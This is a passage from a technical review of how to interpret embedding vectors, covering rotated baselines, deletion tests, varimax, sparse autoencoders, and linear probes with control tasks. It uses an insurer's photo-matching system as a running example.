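$$r \approx \frac{m\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{m^2 s + 1 - s}}.$$

Here *m* is the typical size of the largest of 64 random draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.55. With *s* at 0.176, the formula gives 0.76. If all directions varied equally, *s* would be 1/64 and the result would be 0.31.

Correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 are therefore not enough to show that AlphaEarth's own axes are special. The baseline of 0.76 is a rough estimate, and it is probably too high for rainfall or vegetation because real measurements follow the strong direction only partly. The correlations for the given axes might be well above the true baseline. Researchers could test this by rotating the published vectors and repeating the search, which requires neither Google's weights nor any retraining.

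The correlations hold even without the baseline. A57 rises with rainfall across the United States, so it can serve as a crude indicator of wetness. But without the baseline we cannot conclude that the encoder stores precipitation in A57, or that its coordinates are more meaningful than any other set of 64 perpendicular directions.

The high R² values from all 64 coordinates don't show that the original axes matter, because a weighted sum of the whole vector is just as accurate after a rotation if the weights are rotated too. The land-cover experiments are more promising because decision trees depend on the axes. If the trees needed many more coordinates after a random rotation than the 2 to 12 they needed before, that would be good evidence that the original axes matter.

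### Deleting coordinates

Deletion tests remove some coordinates and measure how much worse the shortened vectors perform. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, studied text encoders that take an instruction along with the text. Keeping only the first quarter of the coordinates reduced performance very slightly. For classification and clustering, the loss remained very small even with less than 0.5 per cent of the coordinates, which is about 20 in a vector of 4,096.

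In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact on Retrieval and Classification Tasks*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six text encoders on 26 tasks. Deleting up to half of the coordinates at random reduced performance by less than 10 per cent. They also found many coordinates, spread throughout the vector, whose removal improved the results, so the effects of harmful and helpful deletions can partly cancel out.

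Deleting a coordinate tests what it adds to the ones that remain, so a coordinate can be meaningful even if deleting it makes no difference. For example, if two coordinates both track rust perfectly, either can be deleted without losing that information, even though both are readable.

Deleting coordinates can also have little effect when none of them has a readable meaning. Suppose we rotate the insurer's 512-number vectors at random, so that every property is spread thinly over all the coordinates, and then delete half of the coordinates. A similarity of 0.92 would typically change by less than 0.01 when we recalculate it from the remaining 256, and search results would barely change. Small losses therefore show that the vector is redundant for the task, but not whether its coordinates are readable.

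A large drop in performance is more informative, but it still doesn't show what the coordinate represents. If deleting the 217th number made the insurer's system miss many reused photos, we would know that the system depends on that number, but not whether it tracks rust, colour or camera angle.

These results also matter for the land-cover study, in which Benavides-Martínez and colleagues report how well the top-ranked coordinates perform, but not how well the same number of randomly chosen ones would. If 12 random coordinates also came close to the full vector's performance on shrubland, the result would be better explained by redundancy in the vector than by anything particular to the 12 coordinates that the ranking picked.

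### An older disagreement about single units

Researchers had already studied whether axes matter in image classifiers. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most activated single units in a network's upper layers. The images for each unit had something recognisable in common, but images collected the same way for random directions, which mix many units, looked just as coherent. The researchers concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random directions.

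Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite result in *Network Dissection*. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, materials, colours and other concepts. For each unit, they compared the regions where it was most active with the marked regions, and counted the unit as a detector if the overlap with some concept passed a fixed threshold. They then rotated the layer's axes in small steps. The further they rotated them, the fewer distinct concepts had a matching unit, although the rotated layer held the same information and was just as useful for classification.

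The test by Szegedy and colleagues is easy to pass. A network that classifies images well places similar images close together, so the images furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, and a viewer can usually find a common theme. Bau and colleagues set a much harder test by fixing the list of concepts in advance and requiring a match in the right part of the image. Random directions can therefore look coherent to a viewer even if the original units match named concepts more often.

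Suppose an auditor sorts the insurer's photos by the 217th coordinate of their embeddings and finds that the top nine all show rusty doors. This only repeats the easier test, which checks whether the top photos for one coordinate look alike. The auditor should also look at the top nine photos for several random directions before drawing any conclusion.

*Network Dissection* shows that training can give a layer preferred axes, but it studied hidden layers with ReLU. CLIP's output comes after steps that favour no axis, so we cannot assume that its coordinates align with concepts as closely as those of the hidden layers do.

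### Coordinates that dominate the score

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three coordinates often accounted for most of the cosine similarity between the vectors that language models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute for each token. These were not the coordinates that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Standardising the vectors, by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, largely removed the distortion in cosine similarity.

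Suppose that one coordinate in the insurer's vectors is always close to 0.8. It then adds about 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) to every similarity score, which is most of the score but doesn't help distinguish one photo from another. Two photos with nothing in common in their other 511 coordinates would still have a similarity of about 0.64, and two photos would reach the threshold of 0.92 with a similarity of only about 0.78 on the rest of the vector.

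Timkey and van Schijndel did not study encoders trained to compare whole inputs, so their finding may not apply to current encoders of that kind. The deletion results offer some indirect evidence that it does not. If three coordinates decided which documents a search returned, deleting half of all coordinates at random would remove at least one of the three seven times out of eight, and performance should fall sharply. Takeshita and colleagues saw no such fall in the six encoders they tested.

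A coordinate with nearly the same value for every input can dominate the similarity scores without changing their order, so a test that deletes it and compares search results would miss it. Contrastive training does not necessarily remove such a coordinate, because adding the same amount to every score leaves CLIP's loss unchanged. The coordinate takes up part of the vector's fixed length and so shrinks the differences between scores, but a lower temperature can compensate.

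The insurer can check its own encoder by taking the stored vectors for many random pairs of unrelated photos and calculating how much each coordinate contributes to their similarity on average. It should also average all the stored vectors and measure the length of the result. The square of that length is the average similarity between two vectors drawn at random, and a large value indicates a large shared component, even one spread over hundreds of coordinates.

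### Controls for a claim about one coordinate

Suppose the insurer's supplier claims that the 217th coordinate tracks rust, because its correlation with an expert's rust ratings is 0.6. An analyst can use a rotated baseline to test whether that coordinate is special. The analyst applies a random rotation to all the vectors and records the correlation of the new coordinate that best matches the ratings. Repeating this a thousand times gives a range of best correlations. If they usually reach 0.6 as well, the vectors hold information about rust, but the 217th coordinate has no special connection with it.

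The analyst also has to account for searching 512 coordinates. With 100 photos, the best of 512 unrelated coordinates would typically reach a correlation of about 0.3 by chance. Shuffling the ratings among the photos and repeating the whole search shows how large a correlation chance alone can produce. Control tasks for probes apply a similar idea to the whole vector. In very large samples, statistical significance does not help in choosing labels, because even negligible associations pass the test. Rahman notes that with a million samples, every nonzero correlation had a p-value below 0.001. The 1,664 pairs in that study, and the more than 17,000 in the Moroccan one, are better judged by the size of the correlation and whether it recurs in other data.

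The analyst should choose the coordinate on one set of photos and measure its correlation on a held-out set that differs in ways that matter in practice. A random split of the insurer's archive may put photos of the same car in both sets. Photos from another region, season or type of camera would be a harder test, just as Moroccan farmland is a harder test for a label that comes from the United States. The analyst should also look at the photos with the highest and lowest values, since high values might mean rust and low values snow.

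A second training run tests whether the label holds for this type of encoder or only for one set of weights. Rahman found that the correlation profiles of AlphaEarth's coordinates were very stable from year to year, with an average agreement of 0.963, but all those vectors came from the same trained encoder. The supplier would have to retrain the encoder from a new random start and search all the new coordinates for rust. If rust turns up at a different position, such as 340, this kind of training may reliably produce a rust coordinate, but not at a fixed position. If no new coordinate beats its rotated baseline, the original match was probably an accident of one training run.

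## Finding or building readable axes

Even if an encoder's own coordinates have no clear meaning, other directions in the same space may have one. A rotation does not change the shape of the cloud that the vectors form, so if photos of rust stick out on one side, a method based on the cloud's shape can still find that direction. Several such methods work on the stored vectors of a finished encoder, without retraining. The alternative is to build an encoder whose coordinates have a stated meaning from the start.

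### Varimax rotation

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958 as a tool for factor analysis, searches all possible rotations for the one that gives items large values on a few axes and values near zero on the others. If $z_{il}$ is the value of item *i* on axis *l* after the rotation, and there are *n* items, varimax maximises

$$\sum_{l}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{il}^4-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} z_{il}^2\right)^2\right].$$

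The bracketed term is the variance of the squared values on one axis. Suppose two photos of wheels lie at (1, 0) and two photos of doors at (0, 1). On each axis, the squared values are two ones and two zeros, with a variance of 0.25, so the total over both axes is 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, every squared value is 0.5 and the total is 0. Given the rotated vectors, varimax would turn them back until wheels and doors each had an axis.

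Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, apply varimax to CLIP's image vectors. They find the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, keep a limited number (50 in one set of experiments) and rotate those. To label an axis, they look at the photos with the highest values on it. They also run a list of ready-made descriptions through CLIP's text encoder and pick those with the highest values on the axis.

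The first test is whether the cloud has preferred directions at all. Rotating each item's vector separately and at random keeps its length but destroys any direction that the items share, so the rotated vectors serve as a baseline. The varimax total was clearly higher for the original vectors than for the rotated ones on photos from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but not on images of pure noise (p = 0.81). CLIP's vectors for real photos therefore have preferred directions, although the test doesn't show what any of them represents.

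Zhao and colleagues also prove that varimax recovers the true axes, apart from their order and signs, under two main conditions. An item's values on different axes must be statistically independent, and extreme values must be more common than in a bell curve. The insurer's archive probably doesn't meet the first condition, since rust is more common on old cars and wet roads often appear with dark skies. Varimax will still return axes in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the true ones.

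Their published examples show how uncertain the labels can be. One axis, which they picked by hand, brings up butterflies feeding on flowers, and the retrieved descriptions match. They describe another, drawn at random from 50, as "screws", but its retrieved descriptions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set, so "long thin objects" might be a better label.

An intervention provides stronger evidence than a set of top photos. Waterbirds is a test set in which the type of bird usually matches the background, and classifiers do badly on birds that don't match. Zhao and colleagues used text descriptions to find the axes that track the background and removed them. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 axes gave 39.0 per cent, so the improvement came from the removal, not the compression. Removing the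 same number of axes at random would be a useful comparison. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the same procedure raised the worst group's accuracy only from 74.2 to 75.1 per cent.

### Sums of word vectors

An encoder such as CLIP offers a shortcut to labels, because it places images and texts in one space. SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings* (2024), describes an image vector as a sum of a few word vectors. It takes a fixed vocabulary of common words and short phrases from image captions and encodes each of them with CLIP's text encoder. For an image vector *z*, it then looks for a list of weights *w* that minimises

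$$\lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad w\ge 0.$$

The columns of *C* are the word vectors. The first term is the squared error of the weighted sum, and the second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to zero. A larger λ gives a shorter description and a larger error. The result for the customer's photo might be 0.5 "car", 0.3 "dent" and 0.2 "silver".

SpLiCE needs no separate labelling step because every direction comes from a word, but it only works if the encoder has a matching text encoder. If the insurer's supplier trained the encoder on pairs of altered photos, there are no word vectors to use. The description can also be misleading when no word fits some property of the image well, because the minimisation then uses whichever words reduce the error, and a reader may take those words literally.

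Zhao and colleagues found that varimax axes reproduce CLIP's vectors considerably more accurately than SpLiCE does with a comparable number of concepts. They also prove a lower bound on the error of any fixed vocabulary that cannot be combined into the true concepts. This bound probably does not explain the difference, because it assumes that word vectors can be combined freely. Thousands of different word vectors will normally span all 512 dimensions, which makes the bound zero. A more likely cause is that SpLiCE uses only a few words at a time and no negative weights.

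### How a sparse autoencoder works

A rotation of 512 coordinates gives at most 512 axes, all at right angles, but photos differ in many more than 512 ways. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a much larger set of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained one with 24,576 features on the 768-coordinate vectors of SimLM, a text encoder for passage search.

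The autoencoder first multiplies the vector *h* by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant to get an activation for each feature. A sparsity rule then sets most activations to zero:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here σ is the sparsity rule. Park and colleagues' version keeps the *n* × *k* largest activations in a batch of *n* passages, so a complicated passage can have more active features than a simple one. They tried averages of *k* = 32 to 128 active features per passage. Other versions replace negative activations with zero and penalise the sum of the rest. The second equation multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to get $\hat h$, an approximate copy of the original vector.

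Training reduces the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ over the vectors of, here, 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. An additional term reactivates features that have stopped activating. The procedure uses no human concepts. It also does not depend on the encoder's coordinates, because rotated features would reproduce rotated vectors equally well.

Park and colleagues labelled the features afterwards. For each feature, they collected the 30 passages with the highest activations and had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, summarise their common theme in at most eight words.

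### One vector as three features and a remainder

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the insurer's encoder outputs only four numbers and the vector for the customer's photo is (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3), which has length 1. A sparse autoencoder represents this vector with three labelled features, each with a direction of length 1.

| Part | Direction | Activation | Contribution | Share of squared length |
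|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Silver paint" | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 64% |
| "Dented door" | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 16% |
| "Wet road" | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 4% |
| Remainder | none in the learned set | – | (0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 16% |

The four contributions add up to the original vector. The three features alone give (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), whose cosine similarity to the original is √0.84, or about 0.917. That is just below the insurer's threshold of 0.92, so the system would not match the photo with its readable version.

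The remainder can also separate photos with identical descriptions. An earlier photo with the same three activations but the opposite remainder would have a similarity of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 to the customer's photo. If the remainder were also the same, the similarity would be 1. The system would flag only one of these two earlier photos.

The directions in this example are at right angles, so each activation is a dot product. With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, most features overlap with others, and there may be several ways to write a vector as a combination of them.

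### What the reconstruction loses

Allowing more active features makes the reconstruction more accurate but each feature less coherent. Park and colleagues measured accuracy by searching with the reconstructed vectors instead of the originals. They used the mean reciprocal rank, in which a query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it comes below tenth. To measure coherence, they gave a language model nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right one time in ten.

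| Average number of active features | Reconstruction error (1 = always predicting the average vector) | Mean reciprocal rank (original vectors: 0.411) | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.859 |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.829 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.808 |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.764 |

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same trade-off in CLIP. The reconstruction accounted for 31.3 per cent of the variation in the vectors with one active feature per image, 66.8 per cent with 20, and 74.9 per cent with 50. Meanwhile, the average coherence of the features fell from 0.37 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is best.

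An auditor who describes the insurer's vectors with features should therefore repeat the decision with vectors reconstructed from those features. If the similarity of the two photos falls from 0.94 to 0.85, the features do not account for the flag.

### Tests with people

Park and colleagues gave six machine learning graduate students the labels and strengths of one passage's features and asked them to find the passage among ten. The other nine were random passages from the same collection. Over 600 passages, the students chose correctly 94.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing.

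The labels clearly convey something about the passages. But random passages from a collection of 8.8 million are usually about different subjects, so a student who can identify the subject will nearly always succeed. The insurer would need a harder test, such as picking the right photo from ten of dented silver doors.

The list of labels also leaves out much of what the vector contains. Before showing the list to the students, Park and colleagues multiplied each activation by a weight that is high for rare features and close to zero for common ones. For a passage about prices and wages in the 1960s, the weighting changed the activation of a feature labelled "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0.00, and that of one labelled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80. The weighting makes sense for identifying a passage, since a feature that is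 active in almost every passage cannot distinguish one from another. But someone who reads only the weighted list will not learn that such a feature makes up a large part of this vector.

The CLIP study tested a score that measures a feature's coherence without labels. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images, as measured by a separate image encoder, DINOv2, with more weight given to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. The researchers then showed people two sets of 16 images, each containing the top images for one feature or one original coordinate, and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Each of the 1,000 questions received answers from three of the 71 participants.

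The majority answer agreed with the score 79.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement was only 55.7 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. For the largest differences, agreement was 93.5 per cent according to the main text and 100 per cent according to the appendix. So the score approximates people's impression of whether a set of images belongs together reasonably well. The study did not ask people to name what the images had in common, or to predict which other images would activate the feature.

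### Comparisons with original coordinates and random networks

In the CLIP study, the original coordinates score about 0.01 for coherence, while the best feature in each autoencoder scores between 0.57 and 1.00. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because a feature is zero for most images and its score depends on the few that activate it. An original coordinate has a middling value for nearly every image, so all pairs get similar weights and the score is close to the average similarity of any two images. That would explain why the standard deviation of the coordinates' scores is only 0.0003. A randomly rotated coordinate would probably score the same. Most features are also much less coherent than the best one. In the last layer, the average feature scores between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the type and size of the autoencoder.

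The intruder test provides a fairer comparison because it uses only top examples. Park and colleagues also ran it on SimLM's 768 original coordinates, and the language model found the intruder 46 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the features. The features are much more coherent, but the original coordinates still score far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions in image classifiers also looked coherent. Running the intruder test on random directions in SimLM's space would show whether its original coordinates are any more coherent.

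In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of GPT-2, an older language model, and, as a control, on those of a copy with random weights. An automatic test of the feature labels did not reliably distinguish the two networks, because features from the random one could also get high scores. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) also warn that random sets of directions may score well on automatic interpretability tests.

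Even a random network produces similar activations for similar inputs, so a feature may respond to one particular word and be labeled accurately. The label then describes a pattern in the inputs, which the network need not have learned in training. An auditor who wants to claim that the insurer's encoder *learned* to represent rust should also apply the same procedure to an untrained encoder of the same design. This requires knowing the architecture, but not the trained weights.

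### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A label that a language model writes from a feature's 30 strongest examples may not fit weaker ones. Park and colleagues' case studies probably include an example of this. A feature labeled "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle" is active for the query "which pathogen depends on living cells" and for a passage on how multicellular organisms defend themselves against bacteria, fungi and viruses. The passage mentions neither stress nor lifestyle. Perhaps the strongest examples came from health advice pages, while the feature responds to immunity in general.

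Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how well such labels predict activations. For each feature, they scored how well its label separated 100 text sequences that activate the feature from 100 that do not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Many labels therefore predict activations only somewhat better than chance, even if they describe the top examples perfectly.

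Better-chosen examples can reduce this problem. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used labels written from ten randomly chosen phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not. In some analyses, they still relabelled the 200 most important features to limit the effect of bad labels. To test the label "rust", the insurer should mix photos from the feature's whole range of activations with photos that do not activate it. Someone who does not know the activations should then mark which photos show rust.

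### Features that change between training runs

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one run with its best match in the other, and counted it as shared if the encoding weights and the decoding weights gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

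Separate training runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 per cent of their features. For an autoencoder with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, the share was 42 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These autoencoders were trained on activations inside a language model, so the percentages may differ for the output vectors of an encoder such as CLIP.

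A feature with a good label may not reappear in another run. One run on Pythia produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its best match in the other run had an average similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the training 96 times on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of the features returned in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent returned in no more than 5 per cent. They found more agreement than Paulo and Belrose, perhaps partly because they used a looser matching rule, which compared only decoding directions, and smaller autoencoders, with 16,384 features. The unstable features activated less often and tended to track word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing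 them affected the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones.

They also found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same subspace. To see how this can happen, they built an artificial set of 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. This is the rotation problem again, within a plane that stays the same across runs.

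In GPT-2, however, the subspace is large. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features span about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. Learning that a feature belongs to this subspace therefore tells an auditor little about its meaning. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their artificial example shows one possible cause of instability, which may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

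Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. Autoencoders with a penalty instead of a fixed number of active features had almost no unstable features (0.3 to 0.6 per cent), but they accounted for less of the variation (83 to 86 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the main version).

The insurer needs only its stored vectors to run the same check. Park and colleagues took about 350 minutes to train one autoencoder on 9.3 million vectors with a single graphics card, so ten runs would take about 58 hours. If "rust" appears in only two of the ten, an auditor should not base an argument on it.

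### Two readings of the same vector

Even if every run found the same features, a vector could have more than one description. For example, suppose three features have directions in a plane: "car door" at (1, 0), "rust" at (0, 1) and "old car" at (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.6, 0.8) equals both 1.6 × "car door" + 0.8 × "rust" and 1 × "car door" + 1 × "old car". Both descriptions use two features and reconstruct the vector exactly, so we can't choose between them using the sparsity rule or the reconstruction error.

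Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some sets of features, any way of encoding the inputs has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features for some inputs. They therefore argue that researchers should measure the stability of both features and activations. They define an autoencoder as nearly identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give almost the same features and activations, apart from order and sign.

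Their main condition for this limits how much features that occur together may overlap. For any list of activations *z* that uses only the features active in two typical inputs, the resulting vector *Dz* must have about the same length as the list itself:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The columns of *D* are the features, and δ should be small. The example above violates the condition, because its two descriptions differ by 0.6 "car door" + 0.8 "rust" − 1 "old car". This difference has length √2 as a list of activations, but the corresponding sum of feature directions has length 0. Nelson and colleagues can check the condition on a trained autoencoder, because they require it only for combinations that occur in the data. They report that their modified autoencoders are more stable than the standard type and have a lower reconstruction error.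 One modification allows negative activations, so the autoencoder doesn't need separate features for a property and its opposite.

Stable features may not correspond to anything people care about. Rocchi and colleagues suggest checking them against concepts that people have labelled in advance. They train a model to predict the labelled concepts, which gives a direction for each, and then test whether a few of the autoencoder's features can add up to that direction. A set of features that fails this test for every familiar concept is suspect. The insurer could run the test with a few hundred photos labelled for rust, broken glass and paint colour. Passing would be evidence that the features involved in those concepts are meaningful, but not that the thousands of others are.

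### Encoders with readable coordinates by design

Some researchers define the coordinates first and then compute their values. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) ask a language model a list of yes/no questions about each text and use each answer as one coordinate. For the insurer, one question might be "Is there visible rust?" The language model is opaque and can answer wrongly, but anyone who looks at the photo can check the answer. This is the main advantage over an autoencoder's features, whose labels are guesses that someone has to test. The drawback is computation, since 200 questions about a million photos require 200 million answers.

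*LDIR* (2025) uses anchor texts instead of questions. Each coordinate is the similarity between the input and one fixed anchor text, as measured by an existing encoder. The vectors take little compute to produce, and people can read the anchor text for each coordinate. However, the similarity scores still come from an opaque encoder. A score of 0.8 for the anchor "a car with a rusty door" could reflect the rust, the door or just the presence of a car.

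Concept bottleneck models, which Rocchi and colleagues review, pass every decision through a layer of concepts that people named in advance. They usually need labelled examples of each concept, and the list may omit something that matters for the task. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) needs no such list because it builds sparsity into CLIP's contrastive training. Much as with the non-negativity constraint, this makes its coordinates more likely to be readable one at a time, but people still have to work out their labels afterwards.

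Jiang and colleagues run a text through the large language model Llama 3.3 70B, apply a sparse autoencoder to the activations for each token, and keep the highest activation of each feature. The resulting vector has 65,536 coordinates, of which 61,521 have labels. To test the method, they compared groups of texts with known differences, such as film genre or tone, and checked whether the five features that differed most between the groups matched the known difference. Another language model scored the matches, giving 1 point for the same meaning and half a point for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Some matches were indirect. For example, one of the top features for texts in an "organized" tone was "Q/A transition points in educational content".

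Park and colleagues give the clearest figures for the loss in performance. They built a search system that discards SimLM's original vectors and matches queries to passages only by their active features. In the table, BM25 is a standard method that matches words.

| System | Mean reciprocal rank | Index size |
|---|---|---|
| SimLM, original vectors | 0.411 | 26.0 GB |
| Features, up to 65 per passage | 0.368 | 1.27 GB |
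| Features, up to 24 per passage | 0.343 | 0.57 GB |
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.67 GB |

The larger feature-based system scores about a tenth lower than SimLM, with an index one-twentieth the size. The real gap may be somewhat larger, because Park and colleagues adjusted the system's settings on the same queries they used for this comparison. On two other sets of queries, the system scored about 4 and 9 per cent lower on a different measure of ranking quality. The gap also depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues report that their readable vectors match or outperform ordinary ones when a user searches for texts with a particular property, such as a certain tone.

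### Why a new encoder does not explain the old one

Suppose the insurer switches to an encoder based on 200 questions, and the customer's photo and the earlier one get the same answer to 195 of them. The shared answers describe what the photos have in common, but they don't explain why the old encoder's score led to a flag. That score may have been high because of something none of the questions covers, such as the camera angle or a compression pattern. Another pair could agree on all 200 answers and still have had a similarity of only 0.8 in the old system.

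Jiang and colleagues state that they use their vectors to interpret data, and that the model that processes a text can be different from the one that generated it. This works well for finding out what a collection of texts contains. But when an older encoder has already influenced a decision, the new vectors can at most give an auditor a hypothesis to test. If they indicate that both photos show a wet road, the auditor can edit the road out of one photo, run the edited photo through the old encoder, and see whether the similarity drops below 0.92.

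## Probes for information held in the whole vector

The whole vector may reveal a known property of the input, such as whether a photo shows a night scene, even if no axis has a readable meaning. The usual test is to train a probe on labelled inputs. The models that predicted rainfall from all 64 AlphaEarth coordinates were such probes.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose people label 2,000 of the insurer's photos as day or night. The auditor trains the probe on 1,500 and tests it on the other 500. The auditor puts all photos of the same car in the same set, so the probe cannot do well on the test by recognising cars. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) applies the same rule to patients.

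A linear probe gives each vector $x$ the score $w^\top x + b$, where the weights $w$ define a direction in the embedding space. Training adjusts the 512 weights and the constant $b$ until night photos tend to score high and day photos low. The auditor then needs to score the test photos without further adjustment, because a linear probe with 512 weights can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 513 training photos.

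The probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If 70 per cent of the test photos show daylight, a probe that always answers "day" is right 70 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 91 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Many studies instead report the AUROC (also called AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen night photo scores higher than a randomly chosen day photo. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the share of night photos.

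Rotating the vectors does not affect an unregularised linear probe, because the best direction rotates with them:

$$(Rw)^\top(Rx)=w^\top R^\top R\,x=w^\top x.$$

In the earlier example with items at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), a probe with weights (0, 1) gives scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. After the 45-degree rotation, a probe with weights (−0.707, 0.707) gives the same three scores. A probe can therefore show what the vector holds even though the encoder's training leaves the axes arbitrary. Penalizing the sum of the probe's squared weights keeps the probe's results unaffected by rotation, but penalizing the sum of their absolute values does not.

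### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe may score well by memorising the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with vectors from ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammatical information in the vectors doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

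| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe is almost as accurate as the large network on real tags but much worse at memorising, so its result is better evidence of what the vectors contain. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

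*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags reveal only the probe's capacity. A vector that identifies the word also makes the control task easier, so a high control score partly reflects the vector. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative measure, how compactly the labels can be described using the vectors. A probe that needs a complicated rule or a lot of data then scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

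*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still recommends control tasks and describes them as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every photo gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns carries over to the test set, and every probe scores at chance. The insurer's auditor could instead give each car a random label and, for this control only, put photos of the same car in both the training and test sets. A high score would show that the probe can recognise individual cars, which is why the main test has to keep all photos of a given car in the same set.

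### When another property explains the score

Suppose most of the insurer's night photos come from a roadside assistance firm that uses one type of camera. A probe for night scenes might then rely on traces of the camera. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a formula for how well the second property could do alone. If it occurs in a share $\pi_1$ of one group and $\pi_0$ of the other, the best AUROC it can give is

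$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{|\pi_1-\pi_0|}{2}.$$

If the firm took 80 per cent of the night photos and 20 per cent of the day photos, predicting night from the camera alone gives an AUROC of 0.8. A probe that scores reliably above 0.8 must use something else about night scenes. A probe that scores 0.78 may be using the camera or may be detecting the light imperfectly. The auditor can distinguish these cases by testing the probe separately on photos from each type of camera, or by balancing the sample so that each type supplies equal numbers of day and night photos.

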